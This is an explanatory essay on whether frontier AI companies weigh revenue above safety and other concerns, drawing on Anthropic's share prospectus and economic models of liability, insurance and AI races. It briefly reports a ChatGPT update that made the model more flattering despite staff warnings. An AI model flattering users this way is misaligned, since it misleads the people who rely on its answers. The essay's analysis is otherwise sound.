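# Does commercial value outweigh safety, justice and environmental concerns when companies deploy AI?

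## What the claim says and what would count against it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, called frontier models in the industry. Each company's deployment decisions cover when to release a new model, who may use it, whether to keep it running once problems appear, where to put the data centres that run it, and how to power them. Many critics, and some of the executives who make these decisions, argue that companies systematically give more weight to the money in more capable AI than to safety, obeying the law, following their own rules, fairness to the people a product harms, or avoiding environmental damage.

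People make this claim in stronger and weaker forms, and evidence that sinks one form can leave another untouched.

### Who decides, and how much money is involved

In most companies the chief executive and senior managers make deployment decisions, with advice from product, legal and safety staff. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. Directors of an ordinary company owe shareholders a duty that can leave little room for other concerns. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, who says that even Twitter directors who thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner had to sell to him, because his offer so far exceeded their advisers' valuation of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against the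 share price.

Anthropic's arrangements are unusually easy to inspect because the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. However, Ortutay reports that the trust elects only three of the seven directors directly. It nominates a fourth, whose appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The trustees also cannot settle everyday decisions. Gadinis points out that if they dislike a decision, they have to go through the effort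 of removing directors. So the founders and their managers weigh revenue against safety from week to week.

Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the three months to 30 September 2026, or about $184 million a day, up from $1,382 million in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Delaying a new model by a day would cost a company much less than its daily revenue, because it would go on selling its old models. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing power rented at short notice.

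Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion by 10 November, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September. Four more quarters like the third would bring in about $68 billion, so sales would have to grow to cover those payments. Anthropic also has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It could therefore afford a slow quarter, but people dispute whether its managers would choose one.

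### Why harm to other people may weigh too little

An externality, in economics, is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the company and its paying customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives the example of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The victims bear the cost, and the price of the product does not include it.

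Anthropic's share prospectus shows the same gap from the company's side. About 30% of it, some 69,800 words, deals with risks. In the opinion piece *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus counts harms only as they might become a cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti would like a second document on harms to everyone else, and gives examples from a register of 103 AI risks, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic content. The complaint is partly unfair, since a prospectus is meant to inform investors, but it does identify which harms a company has a financial reason to notice.

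Liability turns an externality into a business cost by making the company pay for some or all of the harm. Suppose a company earns an extra $500 million by releasing a chatbot now instead of testing it for three more months, and the early release does $800 million of harm to outsiders. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out what users gain from having the chatbot sooner.) If courts make the company pay for a fifth of the harm, or $160 million, it still gains $340 million by releasing now, so it does, although everyone taken together loses $300 million. If courts make it pay for three quarters, or $600 million, it waits because the payment would exceed the extra earnings.

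Nobody knows what that fraction is for AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that builds an application on it, the firm that deploys that application, and the user. A company also cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so victims of a large enough harm will bear some of the cost whatever a court decides. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

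Competition gives companies a reason not to delay a release. A first-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit a company keeps because it released before its rivals. If the advantage is large, a company that delays for more testing may permanently lose customers to a less careful competitor. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off in competition between companies and between countries.

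### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that companies choose revenue whenever it conflicts with another concern. *Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025), a Psychiatric Times commentary on OpenAI, says that "whenever user safety and growth come into conflict, growth wins." According to the commentary, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, despite warnings from its own staff. After public scrutiny, the company introduced a safer model, then relaxed the protections when some users found that model cold. The introduction of the safer model does not fit the commentary's conclusion. A company that always chose growth would not have introduced it unless the scrutiny had begun to threaten growth, and adding that exception produces a different version of the claim.

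In the conditional version of the claim, companies choose revenue unless law, liability or public anger makes harm expensive. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, comes close to this view. Its recommendations include transparency, clearer liability, insurance and government purchasing as ways to make companies bear the costs of unsafe AI, which would be pointless if companies ignored those costs. According to the paper, businesses and governments tend to avoid risk and so demand safer products, while consumers often cannot judge the risk, and some of it falls on other people anyway. When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders may not see the risk at all. If that is right, the same managers should be more careful with a product for banks than with a companion app.

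The weak version is that companies give revenue more weight than society would. This is roughly the market-failure analysis of Bengio and colleagues, who write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the level of precaution that would be best for society. The word "may" is important because externalities can also be benefits. If a university laboratory finds a new drug with the help of an AI model, the model's developer receives a subscription fee, but most of the value goes to patients. Such a company could release too little, or too late. So the weak version is not true by definition, though it is the hardest of the three to refute because people disagree about how much weight society would want safety to have.

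The opposing idea is a race to the top, in which the safer company would gain customers, recruits and good publicity, and its rivals would copy it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for such a race. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's aim as showing that building AI carefully can succeed commercially and making safety something AI companies compete on. Amodei concedes in the essay that commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals do, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed not to.

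Amodei mostly addresses how often safety and revenue conflict, and hopes the answer is "less often than people think". The strong and conditional versions of the claim are about what a company does when they do conflict. Amodei's argument and these versions could both be right, because a company might find that safety is profitable most of the time and drop it when it is not. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

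### Why outcomes alone do not settle it

Counting cautious decisions on one side and harmful releases on the other would be the obvious test, and it does not work.

A cautious decision may also be the profitable one. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public after the model found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. The decision lost the company sales, but it may also have spared it the blame for a wave of hacking and impressed corporate customers. The claim is tested by costly restraint, meaning a delay, limit or refusal that loses the company money compared with its best alternative. Identifying such restraint requires an estimate of what the alternative would have earned, based on what managers could expect at the time. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, President Trump told federal agencies to stop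 using the company's technology and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. Those consequences were expensive, but managers may have expected a milder response when they refused.

Charitable giving is a separate matter from deployment decisions. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, Ortutay reports, and the company has promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good. Neither pledge requires anyone to give up revenue when deploying AI, and both are worth more if the company grows.

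Anthropic's position on pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, is harder to classify because commercial and safety motives could lead to the same behaviour. Amodei's essay on pacing commits the company to admitting outside evaluators now, but leaves limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies and governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and thinks it downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. One explanation is that Anthropic accepts evaluators because they do little harm to its business, and makes slowing down, which would do more, depend on its rivals. Another is that slowing down alone would do little for safety while everyone else kept going.

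That difficulty extends to motives in general. Amodei argues that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. An executive who believes this has a public-spirited reason to want revenue, and may well make the same release decision as an executive who only wants to be rich. Evidence about decisions can therefore test claims about what companies choose much better than claims about why they choose it.

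A harmful release may still be good on balance. A model that gives some users bad medical advice may help many more who have no doctor, and a fair judgement has to count both groups. The company may also not have known about the harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. A company relying on those tests would have released them in good faith, so a record of internal warnings is stronger evidence for the claim than the harm itself.

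Some decisions are also hidden from outsiders. Developers keep to themselves much of what they know about safety problems that arose during development and how their models did on internal tests. Managers may drop a lucrative product because it worries them, or skip a test, without announcing it. The public record is therefore weighted towards scandals, which journalists and litigants uncover, and restraint that companies wanted people to know about. Nobody can say whether the missing cases would, on balance, support the claim or weaken it.

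### What each version predicts

The versions do still differ in what they lead one to expect, especially where someone can estimate the cost of restraint.

| Event | Strong version | Conditional version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay | The company delays only if waiting costs it nothing or pays | It delays if a law, a likely lawsuit or a public outcry makes release dearer than waiting | It sometimes delays at its own expense, but for less time than the risk to outsiders warrants |
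| A fine | It pays and carries on | It ignores a small fine and stops if the fine exceeds the gain | It changes the practice in part and neglects harms that no fine covers |
| A broken promise | It drops any promise that starts to cost revenue | It keeps promises that a court, regulator or angry public can enforce | It keeps some expensive promises and loosens others sooner than outsiders would want |
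| An emissions target | It abandons the target once it slows data-centre building | It meets binding limits and misses voluntary ones | It pays for some clean power, but less than if it bore the cost of the damage |

The row on fines needs explaining because even a company that cares only about money will stop if a fine is larger than the gain. One could therefore stretch the strong version to cover every case of obedience. To be a distinct claim, it has to mean that penalties of the size companies actually face do not change what they do.

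Read that way, the strong version could in principle be refuted by a handful of well-documented cases in which a company gave up a serious amount of money without an outside threat. A few million dollars would be too little for a company of Anthropic's size. Such cases would also count against the conditional version if they were common, as would cases in which companies kept up a harmful practice after it had begun to cost more than it earned. Evidence against the weak version would have to show that companies take at least as much precaution as an informed public would choose, and a company could give up billions of dollars and still fall short of that.

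Anthropic may soon provide a test case. Like several rivals, it has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Rijo reports that in the November version of its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" the framework's definition of progress that AI itself has dramatically accelerated, which would trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this use of AI to build better AI central to the business plan. If Anthropic reaches the threshold and accepts a real slowdown while its rivals press on, the strong version of the claim will be hard to defend. If it redefines the threshold, outsiders will want to know whether new evidence or the burden of complying prompted the change.

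## Economic models of when to release and how much to spend on safety

A company that cared only about profit would still hold some AI systems back, because a dangerous release can cost it money. Economists have modelled which systems such a company would release and whether everyone else would want it to. These models can show when the pursuit of profit leads to too little caution and when it leads to too much. Because they assume that companies put profit first, they are not evidence that real managers do.

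### One company with one risky system

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company that can release a new system in the first of two periods, in the second, or never. The company does not know whether the system is safe, and the chance that it is dangerous is λ. A safe system earns the company 1 in each period and gives consumers a benefit of C beyond what they pay for it. A dangerous one does harm of D to society, of which the company must pay L. All amounts are multiples of one period's profit from a safe system. Second-period results have a weight of δ, which is 1 if both periods matter equally.

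If the company releases now, everyone learns in the first period whether the system is safe. The company goes on selling a safe system, and pays L and withdraws a dangerous one. Its expected profit is

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL.

If it waits, it can spend the first period testing. The test never fails a safe system, but it catches a dangerous one only with probability β. The company then releases in the second period if the test has found nothing, and its expected profit is

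δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L].

The company earns nothing if it never releases. Comparing that with releasing at once and with testing first gives two thresholds for λ. The company releases at once if λ is below 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L) and tests first if λ is between that and 1/(1 + (1 − β)L). Above the second threshold it never releases, because even a clean test result would leave too much risk.

This holds only if the test is good enough, meaning that β is above δ/(1 + δ), which is one half when the periods matter equally. If the test is worse than that, the company skips it and releases immediately if λ is below (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L). Otherwise, it never releases.

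For society as a whole, a safe system is worth 1 + C per period and a dangerous one costs D, whoever ends up paying. Immediate release is therefore worth (1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD. Dividing that by 1 + C gives the company's own formula, with D/(1 + C) where L used to be. The same thing happens with the formula for testing first. Dividing every option by the same positive number does not change which is best, so the company and society agree at every level of danger if

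L = D/(1 + C).

At any other level of liability, their thresholds differ. The reasoning behind the formula is that the company receives only a fraction of the benefit from a safe system, so it weighs benefit and harm correctly when it pays the same fraction of the harm.

Suppose C is 2, D is 30, β is 0.6 and δ is 1. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.) The right liability is then 30/3, or 10.

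| Who decides | Releases at once if λ is below | Never releases if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 0.143 | 0.2 |
| Company paying L = 5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Company paying L = 10 | 0.143 | 0.2 |
| Company paying L = 30 | 0.053 | 0.077 |

If a system has a 22% chance of being dangerous, a company facing a liability of 5 expects a profit of 0.46 from releasing it at once and 0.34 from testing it first, so it releases at once. For society, immediate release is worth −1.92 and testing first is worth −0.30, so it would be better not to release the system at all. Raising the liability to 10 changes the company's expected profits to −0.64 and −0.10, so it drops the system.

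Making the company pay for all the harm would make it too cautious. With a liability of 30 and a 10% chance of danger, it would never release a system whose immediate release would be worth 2.4 to society. Critics therefore have to show that AI companies pay for a smaller share of the harm than they receive of the benefits, not just that they pay for only part of the harm. However, the formula deals only with incentives, not fairness to victims. At the "right" liability of 10, the people harmed would get back only a third of what they lost.

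A court would need to know both C and D to apply the formula, and the company would also have to judge λ correctly. If managers believe the chance of danger is 10% when it is really 22%, they release at once even with a liability of 10. Choi and colleagues contrast their work with a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which regulators cannot observe developers' beliefs about the risk. In that model, an ordinary tax on the harm does not produce the best outcome.

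The results also depend heavily on the company being able to withdraw a dangerous system after one period. This makes an early release partly an experiment, and a more informative one than the test. If the system could not be withdrawn and did the same harm again in the second period, then with L at 5, the company's threshold for immediate release would fall from 0.25 to 0.111, and society's from 0.143 to 0.059. The original assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad advice fairly well, but it doesn't fit a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

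### What a rival changes

Choi and colleagues then add a second, identical company. If both release at the same time, they split the market, and each bears half the liability it would bear alone if its system turns out to be dangerous. If only one releases in the first period and its system is safe, its first-mover advantage lets it keep more than half the market, a share k, after the other releases. The two systems may also be similar, so that if one is dangerous, the other probably is too.

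The simplest case to work through is the one in which tests catch every dangerous system, so that releasing early teaches nobody anything. Let λ be 0.2, L be 5, δ be 1 and k be 0.8, and let the two systems be so alike that both are safe or both are dangerous. The company's expected profits are then:

| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases now | 0.30 | 0.44 |
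| Company tests first | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by releasing now. If it releases while its rival tests, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but it has an 80% chance of holding 80% of the second-period market instead of half, which is worth 0.24. Both companies therefore release now, and each earns 0.30 instead of the 0.40 it would have earned if both had tested first. If C is 2 and D is 30 as before, society gets −1.2 instead of 2.4. This is the race to the bottom that Amodei concedes can happen.

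More similar technology makes the race more likely because a lead is worth most when the rival's system also turns out to be safe, leaving a competitor to stay ahead of. If the two risks were independent, both systems would be safe only 64% of the time, and the lead would be worth 0.192, slightly less than the expected loss of 0.2. Each company would then test first if it expected its rival to do so, but would still release early if it expected its rival to release early, since splitting the market would halve its first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and they find that it greatly widens the range of conditions in which companies release too soon. With a weaker first-mover advantage, such as k = 0.6, both companies in this example would test first regardless of what they expected their rival to do.

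The halving matters here, but it depends on harm growing with market share. That assumption is reasonable for bad medical advice, but less so for an AI model that helps one terrorist build a weapon. Economic models of races in which a single failure is a catastrophe for everyone use different assumptions.

Setting liability at the right level does not necessarily stop the race. With L at 10, both companies would test first when λ is 0.2. When λ is 0.1, the lead is worth 0.27 and the expected first-period loss is only 0.1, so both release early even though they and society would do better if both waited. A liability above 14.4 would stop them, but it would make a company without rivals too cautious. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest more variety in the technology and a weaker first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone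 can download. These aims could conflict, because products built on the same free model will tend to share the same flaws. Where neither is practical, Choi and colleagues think regulators may have to prevent premature releases directly, as under the European Union's AI Act.

A rival can also make a company wait too long. Suppose that tests catch only 75% of dangerous systems, the chance of danger is 24%, the first-mover advantage is small (k = 0.55), the two systems again share the same flaws, and the liability L is still 5. A company that releases alone expects to lose 0.022. If it lets its rival go first, it learns from the rival's release whether its own system is safe and expects to earn 0.342. So neither goes first, and together they earn 0.235 instead of the 0.32 they would have earned if either had gone first. Society would also have gained from an earlier release if the harm D is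 15, for which 5 is the right liability, but it is better off with the delay if D is 30.

Companies that only want profit may therefore race or hold back, depending mostly on how much of a lead they would keep. Choi and colleagues do not estimate the size of that lead, but they give reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage: user data improves a model, a better model helps to build the next one, and customers find it a nuisance to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. They also cite work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weak when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops helping. If customers will readily switch to whichever model is currently best, a company loses little by testing for a few more weeks, and the argument that a race is unavoidable is much weaker.

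### Safety that customers pay for

Choi and colleagues leave out how much a company spends on making its system safer. Tsoy (2026) models that spending in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and takes a more favourable view of competition, at least for some companies. Tsoy assumes that one supplier provides a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. An agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking.

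The supplier first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the supplier, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and chooses how much to sell. More safety data reduces accidents and therefore costs, but each additional example helps less than the one before.

Competition encourages the firms to spend on safety because a firm with fewer accidents can take business from the others. The industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch between firms, so the firms spend more than would maximise their joint profit. Suppose there are five firms, their products are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and avoidable accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles. If the supplier does little safety training itself, Tsoy's formulas imply that the firms will use about 53% more safety data than is best for industry profit.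 That is still about 3% less than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is industry profit plus consumers' gains from the product. Market welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the true shortfall would probably be larger.

Adding competitors does not always make products safer, though. It also lowers each firm's sales and profits, so each has less reason to spend on anything that lowers costs. In Tsoy's model, this effect can reduce the total amount of safety training.

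The supplier is more likely to spend too little. Its training makes every customer's product safer, but it negotiates fees after doing the work and gets only part of what the work is worth. The customers would together be willing to pay for more training, but they can't do so because each negotiates separately. If this is right, the companies that build frontier models have the weakest incentives to spend on safety, and the travel agency is comparatively careful. In the model, a legal minimum for safety would raise spending, but if it were too strict, firms might stop using AI or the supplier might leave the market.

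Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI will not let one firm drive the others out of business. In the main model, the supplier pays nothing for accidents, though Tsoy reports that an extension in which the supplier is liable works similarly. Real suppliers take on some of this risk. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

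Customers may also refuse a more powerful model because it is too risky for them. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Sukwoong Choi, 2026) models a firm, such as a hospital or bank, that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend protecting it from hackers. More capable AI makes the firm more productive. In Choi's model, the AI also gets access to more data and more power to act without approval, so a successful attack does more damage.

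A firm gains θ in productivity from each unit of AI it uses, where θ is the system's capability. Once defence is worth paying for, the minimum total of defence spending and remaining losses is 2√(sθ) − 1 per unit, where s is the severity of a breach. A small rise in capability increases this cost by √(s/θ) times as much as it increases productivity. While θ is less than s, the cost therefore grows faster than productivity, and the firm uses less AI as the system improves. Once θ exceeds s, further improvements lead the firm to use more. If s is 1 or less, better AI never reduces use.

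Sukwoong Choi illustrates this with industry figures for the average cost of a data breach, scaled so that the global average is 1. In healthcare, where the scaled cost is 2, the best level of AI use falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then recovers to 1.34 at a capability of 4. In retail, where the scaled cost is 0.71, the best level rises throughout, from 2.15 to 3.63. Choi acknowledges that the scaling is arbitrary, so these figures do not show that real hospitals are on the downward part of the curve.

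The result depends on more capable systems getting wider access. If a firm gives each system only the data and powers its task requires, capability no longer makes a breach worse, and the effect disappears. An AI developer whose customers think this way has a commercial reason to make its models easier to contain. But those customers consider only their own losses. When Sukwoong Choi assumes that a bank's breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the bank, the bank prefers a level of use of 1.84, while a regulator who could limit the bank's use of AI but not choose its defences would set that level at 0.26. The model also includes only one firm, and Choi notes that competition might push firms to adopt a system they would otherwise reject.

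Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt outsiders, which helps to reconcile these models with the race to the bottom. If a chatbot keeps making things up, its developer loses sales because banks will not trust it with important work, so the developer has good reason to fix the problem whatever the courts do. A rare disaster that mostly hurts outsiders has much less effect on sales beforehand, so the company's incentive to prevent it comes mainly from liability, which deters only up to the amount the company can pay.

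### Bankruptcy and insurance

Bankruptcy limits liability, because shareholders do not normally have to pay a failed company's remaining debts. Suppose the company in the first example has assets of 5. Even if a court set its liability at the correct figure of 10, the company would behave as if it were 5, because victims could not collect the rest. It would go on releasing systems with a 22% chance of danger. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. According to Trout, research on environmental damage finds strong evidence that firms take less care when bankruptcy protects them.

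Insurance can restore the incentive to test because the company has to pay a premium in advance, whereas it might never pay the damages it would owe later. Suppose the law requires the company to buy cover of 10, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. If a system has an 18% chance of being dangerous, society would want it tested first, but an uninsured company would release it at once. With insurance, the premium for an untested release would be 1.8, more than the 1.64 the company expects to earn. Testing first would lower the average premium to 0.72, below the expected earnings of 0.82, so the company would test.

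The law has to require the insurance, because a company has little reason to insure against debts that it would escape anyway. The insurer must also be able to check whether the company did the tests. Otherwise insurance makes matters worse, because a company that has passed its losses to someone else has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their customers, leaving them to pay the first part of any loss, and refusing cover to the careless. Trout reports that insurers in some industries have enforced safety rules and paid for safety research, while in others they have underpriced risks to win business.

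The size of possible losses is a bigger obstacle to insuring AI. Trout estimated in 2025 that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. A sudden bill of that size might then have bankrupted several AI start-ups, including Anthropic, though not Microsoft or Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic's cash and available credit would now cover such a bill seven times over, unless lenders withdrew the credit after a disaster. Insurers can therefore cover roughly the losses that the largest developers could pay themselves. Bankruptcy would limit what these developers pay victims only in much larger disasters, for which the developers could not buy enough insurance. Compulsory cover would change the behaviour of small developers more than that of large ones.

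Existing policies also leave out many of the worst cases. According to Trout, they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that insurers now appear to be preparing to exclude AI risks too. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build up an AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. Cheap cover with few conditions would serve that aim but undermine efforts to make developers more careful.

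Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours a narrow legal requirement that the major developers insure against catastrophes that harm outsiders, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. An insurer owned by one developer alone would not meet the requirement. Trout expects most of the benefit to come from the insurer funding safety research that no single developer has enough reason to fund and protecting the industry's shared reputation, and less to come from solving the bankruptcy problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is a guess about two people, but if it is correct, changing L may affect their decisions much less than the formulas predict.

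## Economic models of companies racing to be first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. In it, a developer can finish sooner by skipping safety work, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, explains that developers skip less safety work if they would be almost as happy to see a rival win, because nobody gets the prize if there is a disaster.

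Later economists' race models still assume that a disaster ruins the company along with everyone else, whereas in models of release timing and liability, a company can leave its victims with most of the losses. In a race model, even a company that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to be careful, but whether it is careful depends on its rivals.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

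Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and doom becomes more likely.

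A much simpler model than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose that firms have equal budgets, that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed, and that the chance of doom equals the share of the winner's budget that went on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom costs every firm 0.5, whoever caused it. If each firm does the best it can given what the others do, the results are:

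| Number of firms | Budget share spent on speed (also the chance of doom) | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 |
| 5 | 35% | −0.04 |

When a firm with one equal rival increases its speed by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5%. With four equal rivals the chance rises by 0.8%, because more of the increase comes from its rivals' chances. With four rivals the firm is also less likely to be the one that causes doom, so its own caution protects it less.

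With five firms, each expects to lose 0.04 by racing. A firm that drops out would expect to lose 0.17, because a disaster caused by one of the other four could still harm it. So all five race, although each would be better off if nobody did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that, above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar result in an investment model the "suicide region."

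The same reasoning explains why a company might sincerely ask for regulation that binds every firm but refuse to slow down alone. If a rule limited all five firms to spending 10% of their budgets on speed, each would expect to gain 0.13. A firm that secretly broke the rule would do best by spending 26%, and would then expect to gain 0.21, so a promise alone would not keep firms to the limit. Bueno de Mesquita likewise says companies may back industry-wide rules partly to ease the pressure on themselves, and not only out of public spirit. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that could convincingly commit to a slower pace would also lead its rivals to slow down somewhat.

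Restricting computing power or other resources does not always make the race safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses once the number of firms passes a critical level. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a case, under some conditions, for having fewer competitors and for a cautious publicly funded project.

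Their result about the number of competitors depends on how they model the danger. One of the three, Polborn, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, players compete by pushing an unsafe activity further, and everyone's survival is at risk if they cross an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. A regulator therefore could not tell from theory alone whether breaking up a large AI company or merging two small ones would make the race safer.

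### When rivals would rather slow down together

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this description, arguing that racing is not in the racers' own interest, partly because it makes their opponents more likely to race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, each would stop if the others did, so they face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

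Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two such firms would slow down without government intervention if they cared only about profit. Each firm continuously chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters arrive, so a hazard of 0.1 per period means roughly a 10% chance of disaster in each period.

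A firm that develops at full speed raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both develop at full speed.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace themselves at speed g, they run no risk, and their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, a profit stream that starts at 1 is then worth

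1/[r − g(α − β)].

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but each future profit arrives only if no disaster has happened first. A constant hazard of λ therefore acts like extra discounting, and the stream is worth

1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, they give up 0.1 per period, so joint pacing beats joint racing only if the hazard is at least 0.1. When the hazard rises as capabilities pull further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

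Preferring to pace together is not enough to make it happen, which is why there is a second cutoff. A firm that is slightly ahead and slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, but escapes the hazard for as long as it stays in front. It will do this even against a rival that never slows down if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. With invented values of 0.5 for α, 0.3 for β and 0.3 for r, this cutoff is 0.25, and the model has three regions:

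| Hazard per period | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5 | Either racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace but can still get stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader's profits are then worth 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had kept racing. The loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to stop a profit-maximising firm from slowing unless it expects its rival to respond.

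The top row, with a hazard of 0.05, is the most worrying for people outside the firms, because racing brings a 39% chance of disaster within ten periods and near certainty eventually. The firms race anyway because they discount the distant future and count only their own lost profits. A race can therefore be harder to stop when the technology is moderately dangerous than when it is very dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to society's losses.

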